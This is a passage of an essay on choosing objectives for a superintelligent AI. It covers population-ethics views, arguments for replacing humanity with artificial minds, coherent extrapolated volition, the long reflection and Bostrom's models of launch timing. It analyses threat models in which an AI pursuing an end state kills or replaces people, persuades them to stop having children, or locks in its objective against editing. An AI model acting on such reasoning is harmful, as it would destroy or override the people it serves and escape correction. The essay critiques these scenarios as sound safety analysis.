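The ceiling also changes how an AI gambles. Assume that all the lives in Bostrom's estimates are equally good. On the total view, a one-in-a-trillion chance of $10^{38}$ computed lives, with nothing otherwise, is worth $10^{26}$ lives. That is a thousand times as much as $10^{23}$ biological lives for certain, so the AI takes the gamble and almost surely ends up with nothing. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. On the Saturation View, a guaranteed outcome $B$ beats a chance $p$ of any outcome at all, with nothing otherwise, whenever

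$$p < \frac{V(B)}{V_{\max}}.$$

The varied population in the toy example has 8.14 of a possible 9, so an AI wouldn't risk it for any prize it had less than a 90% chance of winning. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that diversity might be part of what is good and might grow more slowly in large populations. He thought the stakes would still be astronomical as long as some other significant part of value kept adding up, but on the Saturation View no such part does.

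The view can also count against a world in which everyone gets what is best for them. Suppose billions of people ask their AIs for the best possible life, and the AIs all find the same one. Nobody could be better off, but the result is close to a monoculture. MacAskill suggests that people who value variety might agree to live differently, as people agree to pay for a park.

### Objections to the Saturation View

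The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that a move from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. Replying to readers of *The Saturation View* in May 2026, MacAskill answered that Variety is better as a pattern, not better for each person in it. He added that if the Pareto principle rules this out, it also rules out valuing art, knowledge or nature for their own sake. This is a fair reply, but in making it he concedes that the view belongs with the end-state objectives. He also returned to the analogy with a single life, in which a less-than-perfect moment is no grounds for complaint because the life as a whole is richer. But one person lives through all of those moments and benefits from their variety, whereas nobody lives through all the lives in a varied universe. MacAskill suggests that, morally speaking, perhaps we are all living one life, but anyone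 who takes the separateness of persons seriously will deny that.

The view is also *non-separable*, meaning the value of adding a life can depend on unrelated lives elsewhere. If distant aliens have already had enough similar experiences, another deeply happy human life adds almost nothing. The Forethought draft replies that only similar experiences affect each other's value, so aliens and ancient Egyptians will rarely matter. Tobias Häberli, another forum commenter, agrees that this improves on rival non-separable views. But he notes that the Repugnant Conclusion also involves populations far from normal, so a view that avoids it can't dismiss its own odd results at large numbers. An AI with this objective would have to guess what aliens are like before it could tell what was worth creating.

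Very bad worlds are the hardest case, as MacAskill himself says. If suffering saturates in the same way as happiness, adding suffering to a world that already contains a great deal of it barely lowers that world's value. Suppose that six squares of the toy map already have a negative intensity of a million each. Doubling those intensities adds six million units of suffering but lowers the world's value by only 0.000003. If the same world contains no happiness, creating one being with a welfare of 0.001 raises its value by about 0.001. An AI would therefore accept both changes together, even though the new suffering is as bad for the victims as the old.

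Letting suffering add up without limit avoids this but brings fanaticism back. An AI would then choose certain, enormous suffering over a gamble that would almost certainly lead to a blissful utopia but carried a minuscule chance of sufficiently greater suffering. MacAskill argues that any view with a lower limit on value, if combined with maximising expected value, will have implications as bad as giving additional suffering almost no weight. He may be right, but a designer could take that as a reason not to let an AI maximise expected value over such outcomes. Some readers doubted that varied tortures are worse than uniform ones, and in his May reply he suggests treating all suffering as a single type. That answers their doubt, but the badness of a single type can also reach a limit.

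One reader asked why MacAskill uses a ceiling rather than a logarithm, which also flattens but never stops rising. With a logarithm, enough barely good lives would still outweigh any utopia, although it would take exponentially more of them, and even a tiny chance of a big enough population would again be worth any sacrifice. MacAskill's independent reason for a ceiling is that the map has only so much territory to cover. But he also says that types and distances are, for now, mathematical structures chosen to produce "the axiology we want". Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises the project on these grounds. Lammens makes a similar complaint about the small central square, calling it "philosophical wishful thinking" to assume that barely good experiences are less varied than wonderful ones. MacAskill replies that some experiences, such as creative insight or awe,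 don't exist in a barely good form, whereas few types exist only in that form.

Philosophers normally fit theories to considered judgements, but when designing an AI, the map is the objective, and the AI will create whatever variations the map counts as different. MacAskill rejects a rival theory on which exact copies count once and slightly altered copies count in full, because its best future contains endless near-identical lives that differ in something like the colour of a background object. A Saturation View with a badly drawn map would have the same result.

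### What happens to people alive now

None of these descriptions of the final state refers to any particular person. The eight billion people alive today are less than a ten-trillionth of Bostrom's $10^{23}$ biological lives, and about one part in $10^{28}$ of the lives run on computers. On the total view, an AI should sacrifice all of them if that makes the computed future better by slightly more than one part in $10^{28}$. Under a pure end-state objective, they matter only while they help to bring about the final state, and a superintelligence may not need their help for long.

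Leaving the Sun to humanity would use up only a ten-trillionth of the supercluster's stars. But that one star could support $10^{25}$ computed lives instead of ten billion people, so an AI that maximises total welfare would take it unless something else in its objective forbade this. Reserving a larger region for humanity is one way to combine the two kinds of objective. The Saturation View gives human experiences some protection as long as nothing else resembles them, though a small number of humans might be enough to provide most of the value that such experiences can add. If the view used whole lives as its units, it would favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones, which is why MacAskill prefers to use experiences.

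Some philosophers accept that replacing humanity could be an improvement. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) starts by assuming that people will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of human ones, including consciousness. It also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

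1. It is wrong to gain a little now at a far greater cost to future generations, for instance by ruining the climate, even if our choice changes who will exist.
2. Because of the non-identity problem, the wrong can't lie in making anyone worse off. It must lie in choosing a lower level of welfare over a higher one.
3. If so, there is just as much reason to choose a much higher level when that costs us comparatively little.
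4. Artificial minds could have much better lives than humans and use fewer resources.
5. People should therefore let humanity die out and leave the resources to them.

Shiller rules out replacing humans by force or killing. He imagines each generation having fewer human children, or none, and the last humans living comfortably among their artificial successors. He doesn't want to bar anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether replacement is a duty or just "the good and decent thing" to do. He gives little weight to the objection that replacement would reduce diversity, because artificial minds could be far more varied than humans, and a token human population could survive in small communities.

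The third step is the weakest. People who want grandchildren, or want human heirs to their language and traditions, might not regard extinction as a small loss. Shiller considers attachment to one's own species a bias like attachment to one's race or sex, but people can want their own projects to continue without believing that other beings matter less. His restrictions on method also depend on the condition that people lose little and on respect for their choices, and an end-state objective includes neither. If killing everyone were quicker and just as safe, an AI pursuing only the final state would have no reason to wait for a gentle decline.

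### The world-destruction argument

Philosophers usually raise this worry against negative utilitarianism, the theory that our only duty is to minimise suffering. It implies that someone who could painlessly kill every sentient being should do so. Many take this as a reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, argues that this is a mistake because ordinary utilitarianism has a similar implication. It implies that it would be right to kill everyone on Earth and replace them with beings whose total welfare would be slightly greater, even if Earth were already a paradise without suffering. Knutsson finds killing for the sake of extra happiness harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering, which at least resembles euthanasia or shooting an attacker.

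Defenders of either theory can say that such an act would almost never be best in practice, because it might fail and because people who are willing to compromise achieve more of their aims. They can also say that good utilitarians will cultivate a character that makes mass killing unthinkable. Knutsson replies that the act would still be right by the theory's own standard whenever it had the best results, and that a dictator or a president might do the most good by being prepared to do it. He discusses AI as the most realistic case. An AI that wiped out humanity might spread through space and create vast numbers of sentient beings, which gives a negative utilitarian a strong reason not to build one. For an ordinary utilitarian, such an AI could carry out the replacement, although Knutsson thinks a careful and peaceful approach would plausibly be better because so much could go wrong.

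Both practical defences are weaker for a superintelligence than for a person. An agent without rivals doesn't need anyone's cooperation, and an AI that maximises a ranking of outcomes has no character apart from that ranking. MacAskill notes that his view is only about which outcomes are better, and that one needn't always do what leads to the best outcome. A person can therefore think a world of blissful robots better than ours and still refuse to kill to bring it about. An AI with the same ranking as its objective would have no reason to refuse unless its designer gave it one.

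### Replies from rights, persons and uncertainty

Torres separates *going extinct*, the process by which people die out, from *being extinct*, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. On *equivalence views*, which Torres favours with some qualifications, nothing else about extinction is bad. On *further-loss views*, the condition is also bad, because of the lives, art or knowledge that will never exist. *Pro-extinctionists* think the condition would be better than humanity carrying on, although most of them oppose killing anyone to reach it. Torres applies these views to two ways a superintelligence might end humanity.

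| | The AI persuades everyone not to have children | The AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence views | Not bad, if people choose freely | Very bad, because of the suffering and deaths |
| Further-loss views | Very bad, because the future is lost | Worse still, though often mainly because the future is lost |
| Most pro-extinctionist views | Good | Terrible while it happens, but leads to a better condition |

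The further-loss views assume that nothing valuable takes humanity's place. Torres points out that some supporters of these views define "humanity" broadly. Bostrom has defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Greaves and MacAskill include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. Under Bostrom's definition, an AI could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. The objective "prevent human extinction" would therefore protect nobody now alive unless it also specified who counts as human.

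Person-affecting views protect living people directly. If only their welfare counts, no number of happier successors can justify killing them. Torres cites a similar argument from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles nobody could reasonably reject. Living people could reasonably reject a principle that lets an AI kill them, while merely possible people can't reject anything. However, these views allow humanity to end voluntarily. Whether that would harm the last generations is partly an empirical question. Torres cites Samuel Scheffler's argument that many people would become despondent if they knew that nobody would come after them, though the last humans in Shiller's scenario would at least have successors.

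Rights can limit an AI's actions whatever final state it aims for. Socrethics, a website on suffering-focused ethics, notes that some philosophers add human rights to negative utilitarianism as a side constraint for this reason. A constraint against killing and forced sterilisation would rule out the most frightening routes to replacement. It wouldn't stop a superintelligence from persuading people not to have children, which a skilled enough one could do even with bad arguments. The constraint would also have to cover persuasion, as it would for an AI that changes people's desires to make them easier to satisfy.

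Another reply is that nobody should be confident enough in one theory to risk humanity on it. In the online discussion *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, one contributor calls doing so "ludicrously monomaniacal and overconfident" and adds that even fully convinced consequentialists would have wanted to commit themselves against it in advance. Shiller too considers it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether artificial minds are conscious. But doubt alone doesn't restrain an AI that maximises expected value. If it thought there was one chance in a trillion that computed minds have experiences, the total view would still favour $10^{38}$ of them over $10^{23}$ biological people. Uncertainty is a better argument for delay, though it protects people only until the AI has made up its mind. An AI that keeps humanity alive can still replace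 it later, whereas one that destroys humanity may find out too late that the minds replacing it feel nothing.

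## Leaving the final state to be worked out later

An AI whose objective is a fixed list of what civilisation should contain will carry out that list even if it is wrong, and has a reason to stop anyone from editing it. The result would be *lock-in*, a state in which nobody can change a society's values or institutions.

Bostrom made this objection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Parisians in the sixteenth century burned cats for entertainment, and slavery was still widespread in the American South in the 1860s. The present generation probably has comparable blind spots. Even a designer who knew that hedonism was true would have to decide how to weigh intensity against duration, whether two exact copies of a brain state contain twice the pleasure, and what to do about tiny chances of enormous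 pleasures. If there were ten such questions and the designer had an 80% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting them all right would be about 11%.

A designer could instead give the AI a procedure for finding the right final state, or an intermediate state to aim for.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known procedure comes from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is actually in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition* is box B, and someone who wants to help him should go by the volition. Yudkowsky would have an AI work out what all of humanity would want under four conditions:

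1. People know more. Fred would ask for box B.
2. They think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. With an extra week to think, someone might find a much simpler way to get what they want.
3. They are more like the people they wish they were. Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. His extrapolated volition doesn't include killing Steve.
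4. They have "grown up farther together". People's views develop through contact with other people, so the AI shouldn't extrapolate each person in isolation.

The procedure starts with everyone alive today, and the programmers get no more say than anyone else. The AI then looks for *coherence*, meaning strong agreement between people's extrapolated wishes. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity can outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. A wish also counts for less if the AI can't predict it reliably, or if it would be very hard to explain to the people it is attributed to.

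Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. (Two days after first writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that rules like these might belong in the world people end up choosing, not in the starting procedure.)

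Where people's wishes don't agree, the AI leaves the options open until they decide. If it can't make sense of humanity's wishes, it should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky would let it try a few other reasonable definitions of what people want, but he accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent.

The procedure is meant only as a starting point and could replace itself with a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. It is therefore neither an individual-welfare objective nor an end-state objective. People's extrapolated wishes might favour long lives for everyone now alive, a particular kind of galactic civilisation, or an equal share of resources for each person to use as they like.

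Yudkowsky considered extrapolating each person's volition separately, which would lead to something like Yampolskiy's personal universes. He objected that this can't be undone, because separate individuals have no way to rewrite the rules that govern how they interact, whereas a collective procedure can still let everyone go their own way. He also worried that an AI that followed only an infant's own volition might turn it into something other than an adult human, since a six-month-old has no wish to become one.

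A collective procedure can go wrong if most people are selfish. Suppose only 20% of humanity would care about fairness even after extrapolation. The other 80% might agree that people can do anything they want with their own computing power, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility". He still refused to add a bill of rights because he thought that would amount to taking over the world and expected to get at least three out of any ten rights wrong.

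Instead, he suggested that the programmers might appoint a *Last Judge*, someone who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. The job would be extremely hard because the judge would have to distinguish moral progress that looks horrible from things that are horrible, using only present-day moral views. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 would have been horrified by much of it, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

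### Asking the AI to do what is right

One of Bostrom's alternatives is *moral rightness*. The AI would aim to do whatever is morally right and use its superior intelligence to work out what that is. If torture is wrong, it stays wrong even if 80% of people would allow it. The designer also wouldn't need to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. If the AI concluded that there are no moral facts, it could fall back on coherent extrapolated volition or shut down.

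An AI that does what is right may be terrible for us. If the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might turn everything within reach into hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible), which would probably kill everyone.

Bostrom's second proposal, *moral permissibility*, is for the AI to do what our coherent extrapolated volition would prefer among the actions morality permits. This leaves people many options if morality consists of a few prohibitions. But if only the best action is permissible, the AI makes hedonium under this proposal too.

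| What the AI discovers | Coherent extrapolated volition | Moral rightness | Moral permissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only maximising pleasure is permissible | Does what people would want, even if it is wrong | Makes hedonium, and everyone probably dies | Makes hedonium, and everyone probably dies |
| Morality forbids only a few things | Does what people would want, even if it is forbidden | Does something permissible, though the goal doesn't specify what | Does what people would want, within the limits |
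| There are no moral facts | Does what people would want | Falls back on extrapolated volition or shuts down | Shuts down |

In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014) adds that the AI might discover that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys, in which case the best possible world is an empty one. Most people say they are happy, but evolution may have given us false beliefs about that.

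But if a person-affecting view is correct, an AI pursuing moral rightness could protect the people now alive. A designer who chooses moral rightness lets the AI choose between the two kinds of objective, without knowing which it will pick.

Bostrom prefers a compromise that sets aside the Milky Way for humans, animals and their descendants, leaving a hundred billion other galaxies for hedonium. He thinks someone can prefer this and still give morality great weight. Haggstrom disagrees, because the choice affects only the Milky Way, where it might mean that $10^{24}$ beings thrive instead of $10^{45}$ even happier ones. He says that pointing to the other galaxies is like excusing a murder because seven billion people are still alive. Haggstrom admits that he shares Bostrom's preference, but his argument is correct for any view that simply adds up welfare. The other galaxies matter to the choice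 if value levels off as hedonium accumulates, as on the Saturation View, but that view wouldn't support filling the universe with hedonium anyway.

### The long reflection

Toby Ord and MacAskill would leave more of the thinking to people. *What is existential security* quotes the three-phase strategy from Ord's book *The Precipice*. In this strategy, humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It then undertakes a *long reflection* to work out what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards tries to achieve it.

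MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating for ten thousand years before anyone settles other stars. If civilisation lasts a billion years, the debate would take up the same share of its lifespan as about seven hours in an eighty-year life.

Security has to come first because even small risks add up over such a long period. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The precipice* reports that Ord puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. If every century were that dangerous, the chance of getting through ten thousand years would be

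$$\left(\tfrac56\right)^{100} \approx \frac{1}{83{,}000{,}000}.$$

For a 90% chance, the risk would have to fall to about 0.1% per century.

In MacAskill's version, AI systems would do moral philosophy and offer people arguments, perhaps even new moral experiences, but people would make the judgements, at least at first. Although he is sympathetic to the idea that there are moral facts, he has called it reckless to tell an AI to find out what is right and then do it, which is what the moral-rightness proposal would do. A society can reconsider a wrong conclusion even if it took a thousand years to reach, but an AI that acted on one by converting the galaxies could not undo the change.

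*For A Deep Reflection* notes that Ord didn't intend the idea as an exact proposal. But even a rough version faces a problem described in *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum. Almost eliminating existential risk will probably require large, irreversible decisions about space, global government and human enhancement, which people were supposed to reflect on first. For ten thousand years, for instance, someone has to stop every group on Earth from launching its own settlers. If a superintelligence does this, its designer can postpone choosing a final objective but must still give it an interim one, and a poorly chosen interim objective could become permanent.

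### Viatopia

MacAskill generalises the idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A *viatopia* is an intermediate state of society that is on track for a *eutopia*, a future close in value to the best feasible one, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness may not know where they should end up, but they know that climbing to higher ground will help. The long reflection is one form a viatopia could take.

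MacAskill describes such a state with an idea from Rawls, who used "primary goods" to mean things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society might have primary goods too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. MacAskill adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging public debate so that people come to accept the better arguments over time. He calls the list provisional.

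Aiming for such a state makes sense if reflection improves the eventual choice by enough. Let $p$ be the chance that a final state chosen today would be a eutopia, $q$ the chance after reflection, and $r$ the chance that a catastrophe or an early lock-in ends the reflection first. Waiting gives the better chance of a eutopia whenever

$$(1 - r)\,q > p.$$

If $p$ is 10% and $q$ is 50%, waiting is better as long as $r$ is below 80%. But if reflection raises the chance only from 10% to 12%, $r$ has to be below one in six, which is Ord's estimate of the risk from a single century.

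MacAskill presents viatopia as a guide for society, but it is harder to use as an AI's objective. An AI could rank outcomes by the probability that they lead to a eutopia, but to estimate that probability it would need some idea of which futures are eutopias. If it is confident about that, it has little reason to stop at an intermediate state. The designer could instead make the listed conditions the objective, but the AI might then keep a wide variety of futures possible by preventing anyone from ever choosing one.

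### Popper's case against utopian engineering

In the 1940s the philosopher Karl Popper criticised what he called utopian engineering, rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint of the ideal state. He was writing about Plato, Marx and twentieth-century totalitarianism, but his argument also applies to any AI with a fixed end-state objective. It has three main premises.

*The right end can't be known in advance.* The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarises an argument that Popper thought incontestable. The growth of knowledge affects what societies do, and nobody can predict future knowledge, because then they would already have it. So nobody can predict how society will develop. A superintelligence weakens the premise that future knowledge is unpredictable, since it may already know most of what human scientists would discover over the next thousand years. But it can't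 predict its own discoveries any more than we can predict ours. It could make society predictable through lock-in, by preventing it from changing, which according to Popper is what Plato wanted for his ideal city.

Knowing what will happen also doesn't tell us what to aim for. *Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism* (2018) reconstructs the argument of Popper's essay *Utopia and Violence* from the assumptions that people have different ultimate ends, that these ends sometimes conflict, and that reason can't settle the conflict. Popper concludes that utopians end up using force against people with other utopias. A superintelligence might persuade its opponents instead of fighting them, but that would show only that it is persuasive, not that its goal is right. Coherent extrapolated volition is a gamble that Popper was at least partly wrong about the third assumption,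 and that many of these conflicts would disappear if people knew more and thought better.

*Large plans can't be corrected.* If a government changes one tax and unemployment rises, economists have some chance of finding the cause. If it changes everything at once, nobody can tell which measure caused which unexpected effect. Popper also thought that a blueprint for society "demands a strong centralized rule of a few", as quoted in the 1951 essay *The Politics of Democracy*. Rulers like that tend not to hear complaints. A superintelligence could simulate its plans beforehand and monitor the results closely, so it would be much better at correcting its methods. But it would not correct a mistaken objective, because it would judge every result by that objective. Afisi (2020) explains in *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering* that Popper wanted every change to remain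 open to criticism. That depends on who can stop the plan, however clever the planner is.

*Present people bear the harm.* Popper held that each generation has an equal claim, and that the living have a claim not to be made unhappy where this is avoidable. This is a moral premise, and greater intelligence does not weaken it. A superintelligence might create so much wealth that nobody had to suffer for the sake of the future, but an AI whose only objective is an end state has no reason to spare anyone unless doing so helps to reach that state.

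Popper's alternative was *piecemeal engineering*, which means finding the worst and most urgent evils and fighting them one at a time. MacAskill accepts much of the case against utopias, since past generations were confident about ideal societies that now look dreadful. But he thinks the piecemeal approach lacks direction. The transition to superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and people will need some way to prioritise, for example when deciding whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow down to become wiser and safer. Piecemeal reform either doesn't settle such choices or, he fears, favours quick gains over humanity's long-term prospects.

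This is a little unfair to Popper, whose method does set a priority by putting the worst evils first, and human extinction would surely be one of them. A better reason to doubt the method is that it relies on trial and error, and people can't learn from an error that kills them or puts an unchangeable AI in charge.

Viatopia addresses some of Popper's worries because it leaves the end open and relies on public argument, but it is still a large plan. A reader of the Forethought newsletter complained that there is no "we" who could agree on it, and that expecting a useful consensus is a kind of utopianism. MacAskill also wants viatopian institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which would make them hard to correct if they turned out to be badly designed.

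### Whose views the AI extrapolates

Yudkowsky accepted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Bostrom lists some of the choices it involves, such as whether the starting group should include fetuses, people with severe dementia, the dead, future generations, animals and digital minds. He suggests starting with adults alive when the AI is created and letting their extrapolated wishes determine whether to include anyone else. That works if the adults are generous. But the AI acts only where there is broad agreement, so a stubborn minority could block protection for animals or digital minds, who would have no say.

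Including digital minds from the start would let anyone who can copy a mind a billion times dominate the result, and any rule to prevent this will favour some groups over others.

Yudkowsky hoped that his proposal would give people less reason to fight over the first superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist could both support it because each expects that wiser people would share their view. At least one of them is mistaken, so their agreement may end when the AI gives its answer, and by then it could be too late to object.

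### If reflection doesn't converge

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes are about facts, so they should shrink as people learn more, and others come from poor reasoning. He also argues that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so the two men's wishes agree.

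This is plausible for torture and famine. It is much less plausible for population ethics, where people who think further will learn that they have to give up at least one of Arrhenius's conditions but may not learn which. The result may also depend on how people's thinking develops. Yudkowsky himself says that different versions of Fred, after years of study, would probably design different AIs.

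Convergence isn't proof of success either. Ord notes in *The precipice* that ideas spread partly for reasons other than their truth, which is why he wants a culture of rigorous debate. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people can do moral philosophy away from the situations it is about. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* raises the worry that restricting physical progress for so long could damage people's ability to reason and to improve morally. A stagnant society might reach agreement only because its members had stopped coming up with new ideas.

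If people don't converge, the AI can't stay out of the matter. Ann still wants the distant galaxies left alone and Bob still wants to fill them with hedonium. If the AI keeps everyone on Earth until they agree, Ann gets what she wants, and if it doesn't, Bob can launch his probes. MacAskill has suggested a compromise in which different parts of the universe serve different values, but someone would have to choose the terms.

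### People who die in the meantime

Keeping options open is usually cautious, but it disadvantages people who don't have much time. A ten-thousand-year reflection is short for a civilisation but lasts more than a hundred human lifetimes. Anyone who dies during it loses all their options, even if civilisation keeps all of its own. A reflection that outlasts the people now alive is worth little to them, so an instruction to an AI to preserve options needs to specify whose options count.

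The two aims conflict less if the AI meets urgent needs first and leaves decisions about civilisation's final state for later. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want "emergency first aid" from the AI, not a plan for their whole future. It could cure fatal diseases straight away, before philosophers agree on how to use the galaxies.

Even curing people has some effect on the reflection, because moral change has often come partly from younger generations replacing older ones. A population that stopped dying might keep its present opinions for much longer. This is a reason to help people reconsider their views, but it hardly justifies letting them die. The harder problem is that if the designers spend fifty years making sure the AI will leave the future open, many of the people it was meant to help will die before it is switched on.

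## What each objective implies for the speed of AI development

In 2003 Bostrom worked out how long a delay the total view would accept in exchange for safety. Suppose civilisation could last a billion years. Starting a year late loses a billionth of that, while one more percentage point of chance that it happens at all is worth a hundredth of it. That is as much as

$$0.01 \times 10^9 = 10 \text{ million years}$$

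of delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom put the figure at more than 10 million. Nobody could hold technology back for anything like that long, and he concluded that in practice someone with the total view should simply minimise existential risk.

Existing people can't wait ten million years, so Bostrom argued in the same paper that anyone who cares mainly about them must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age before the technology arrives. This is a reason to develop technology quickly. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of his 2014 book, gives the same reason. In his 2026 paper on timing, he quantifies this tradeoff.

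### Launching now or never

Bostrom thinks that building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky heart surgery, because a patient who refuses the operation will die anyway. His simplest model has two options, launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability $x$ of failure, launching increases life expectancy when

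$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

or when $x$ is below about 97%.

The general condition allows for changes in the quality of life. Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate $m$, a person can expect to live another $1/m$ years, so launching is better when $(1-x)\,q_1/m_1$ is greater than $q_0/m_0$. Rearranged, this is

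$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\, m_1}{q_1\, m_0}.$$

If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives and doesn't improve them, the limit falls to 33%.

The limit also depends on what happens if the launch fails. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept an even higher chance of misalignment. Several readers of the paper countered that a failed launch could be worse than death. If one failure in ten kept everyone alive for 1,400 years in a condition as bad as ordinary life is good, the limit would fall from 97% to 88%.

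### When to launch

Waiting can make a launch safer, so the more realistic question is when to launch. Let $p_0$ be the risk of catastrophe today and $r$ the rate at which safety work reduces it. If the launch happens after $t$ years, a person alive now can expect to live another

$$E(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\left(1 - p_0 e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

years. The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives

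$$p_0 e^{-rt} = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

The left side is the risk that remains at time $t$. The rule is therefore to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to the level on the right, which takes

$$t^* = \frac1r \ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

years, or no time at all if the risk is already that low. The best waits in Bostrom's model include the following.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
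|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

When the starting risk is high, the model's optimal wait is longest if safety improves slowly. Faster progress shortens the wait because the safety work is finished sooner. If safety hardly improves at all, the best choice in the model is to launch now, even at a risk of 80%, because people would die during the wait for little reduction in risk.

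All these figures count a year of life in the year 3000 as much as one that starts tomorrow. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth only about 33 present years, and the 40 years about 18. In the choice between launching now and never launching, this alone brings the acceptable risk down from 97% to 44%. Bostrom then adds two further adjustments. One makes life after a successful launch twice as good. The other makes each extra year count for less than the one before. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best waits are:

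| Assumptions | Risk today 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good afterwards | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with extra years counting for less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. If life is no better after the launch, impatient people have less reason to take risks for the sake of distant centuries. When today's risk is 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. But if life becomes twice as good, impatient people also want the improvement soon, and the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

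Beyond a certain point, making the prize bigger has little effect. Without discounting, even an endless life of perfect bliss couldn't justify launching at a risk above $m_0/(m_0 + r)$, which is about 19% when the risk falls by 10% a year. With a prize that large, all that matters to people is their chance of getting it, and waiting improves that chance as long as safety work removes more risk than ordinary deaths add.

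### The same case under both objectives

Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls continuously at a rate of 10% a year. For existing people, $m_0$ is 1/40 and $m_1$ is 1/1,400, so they do best if the launch happens when the risk reaches

$$\frac{0.025 - 0.0007}{0.025 + 0.1} \approx 19.4\%.$$

The risk is already close to that. It gets there in $10 \ln(0.2/0.194) \approx 0.29$ years, or about three and a half months. (The 8.1 months in Bostrom's table are for a risk that is exactly 10% lower after each year, which is a slightly faster fall.)

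An end-state objective needs a different calculation. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) ignores how long anyone lives and maximises the chance that humanity survives to realise its potential. While it waits, humanity runs a background risk of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war. A successful launch ends that risk. If the background risk is $b$ a year, the chance of survival is

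$$S(t) = e^{-bt}\left(1 - p_0 e^{-rt}\right).$$

Waiting one more year loses a fraction $b$ of this chance and gains something from the fall in AI risk. The two balance when

$$p_0 e^{-rt} = \frac{b}{b + r}.$$

With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the right side is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. The risk falls to that level after $10 \ln(0.2 \times 101)$ years, or about 30 years.

The two rules have nearly the same form. In each, the risk worth accepting depends on how fast what the objective values is being lost, compared with how fast the launch is getting safer. In this model, people alive today die at a rate of 2.5% a year, while civilisation has only a 0.1% chance of ending each year. That difference explains almost all of the gap between three and a half months and 30 years.

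| Launch | Risk at launch | Expected remaining years for people alive now | Chance that civilisation survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1,120 | 80% |
| After 3.5 months | 19.4% | 1,120 | 81% |
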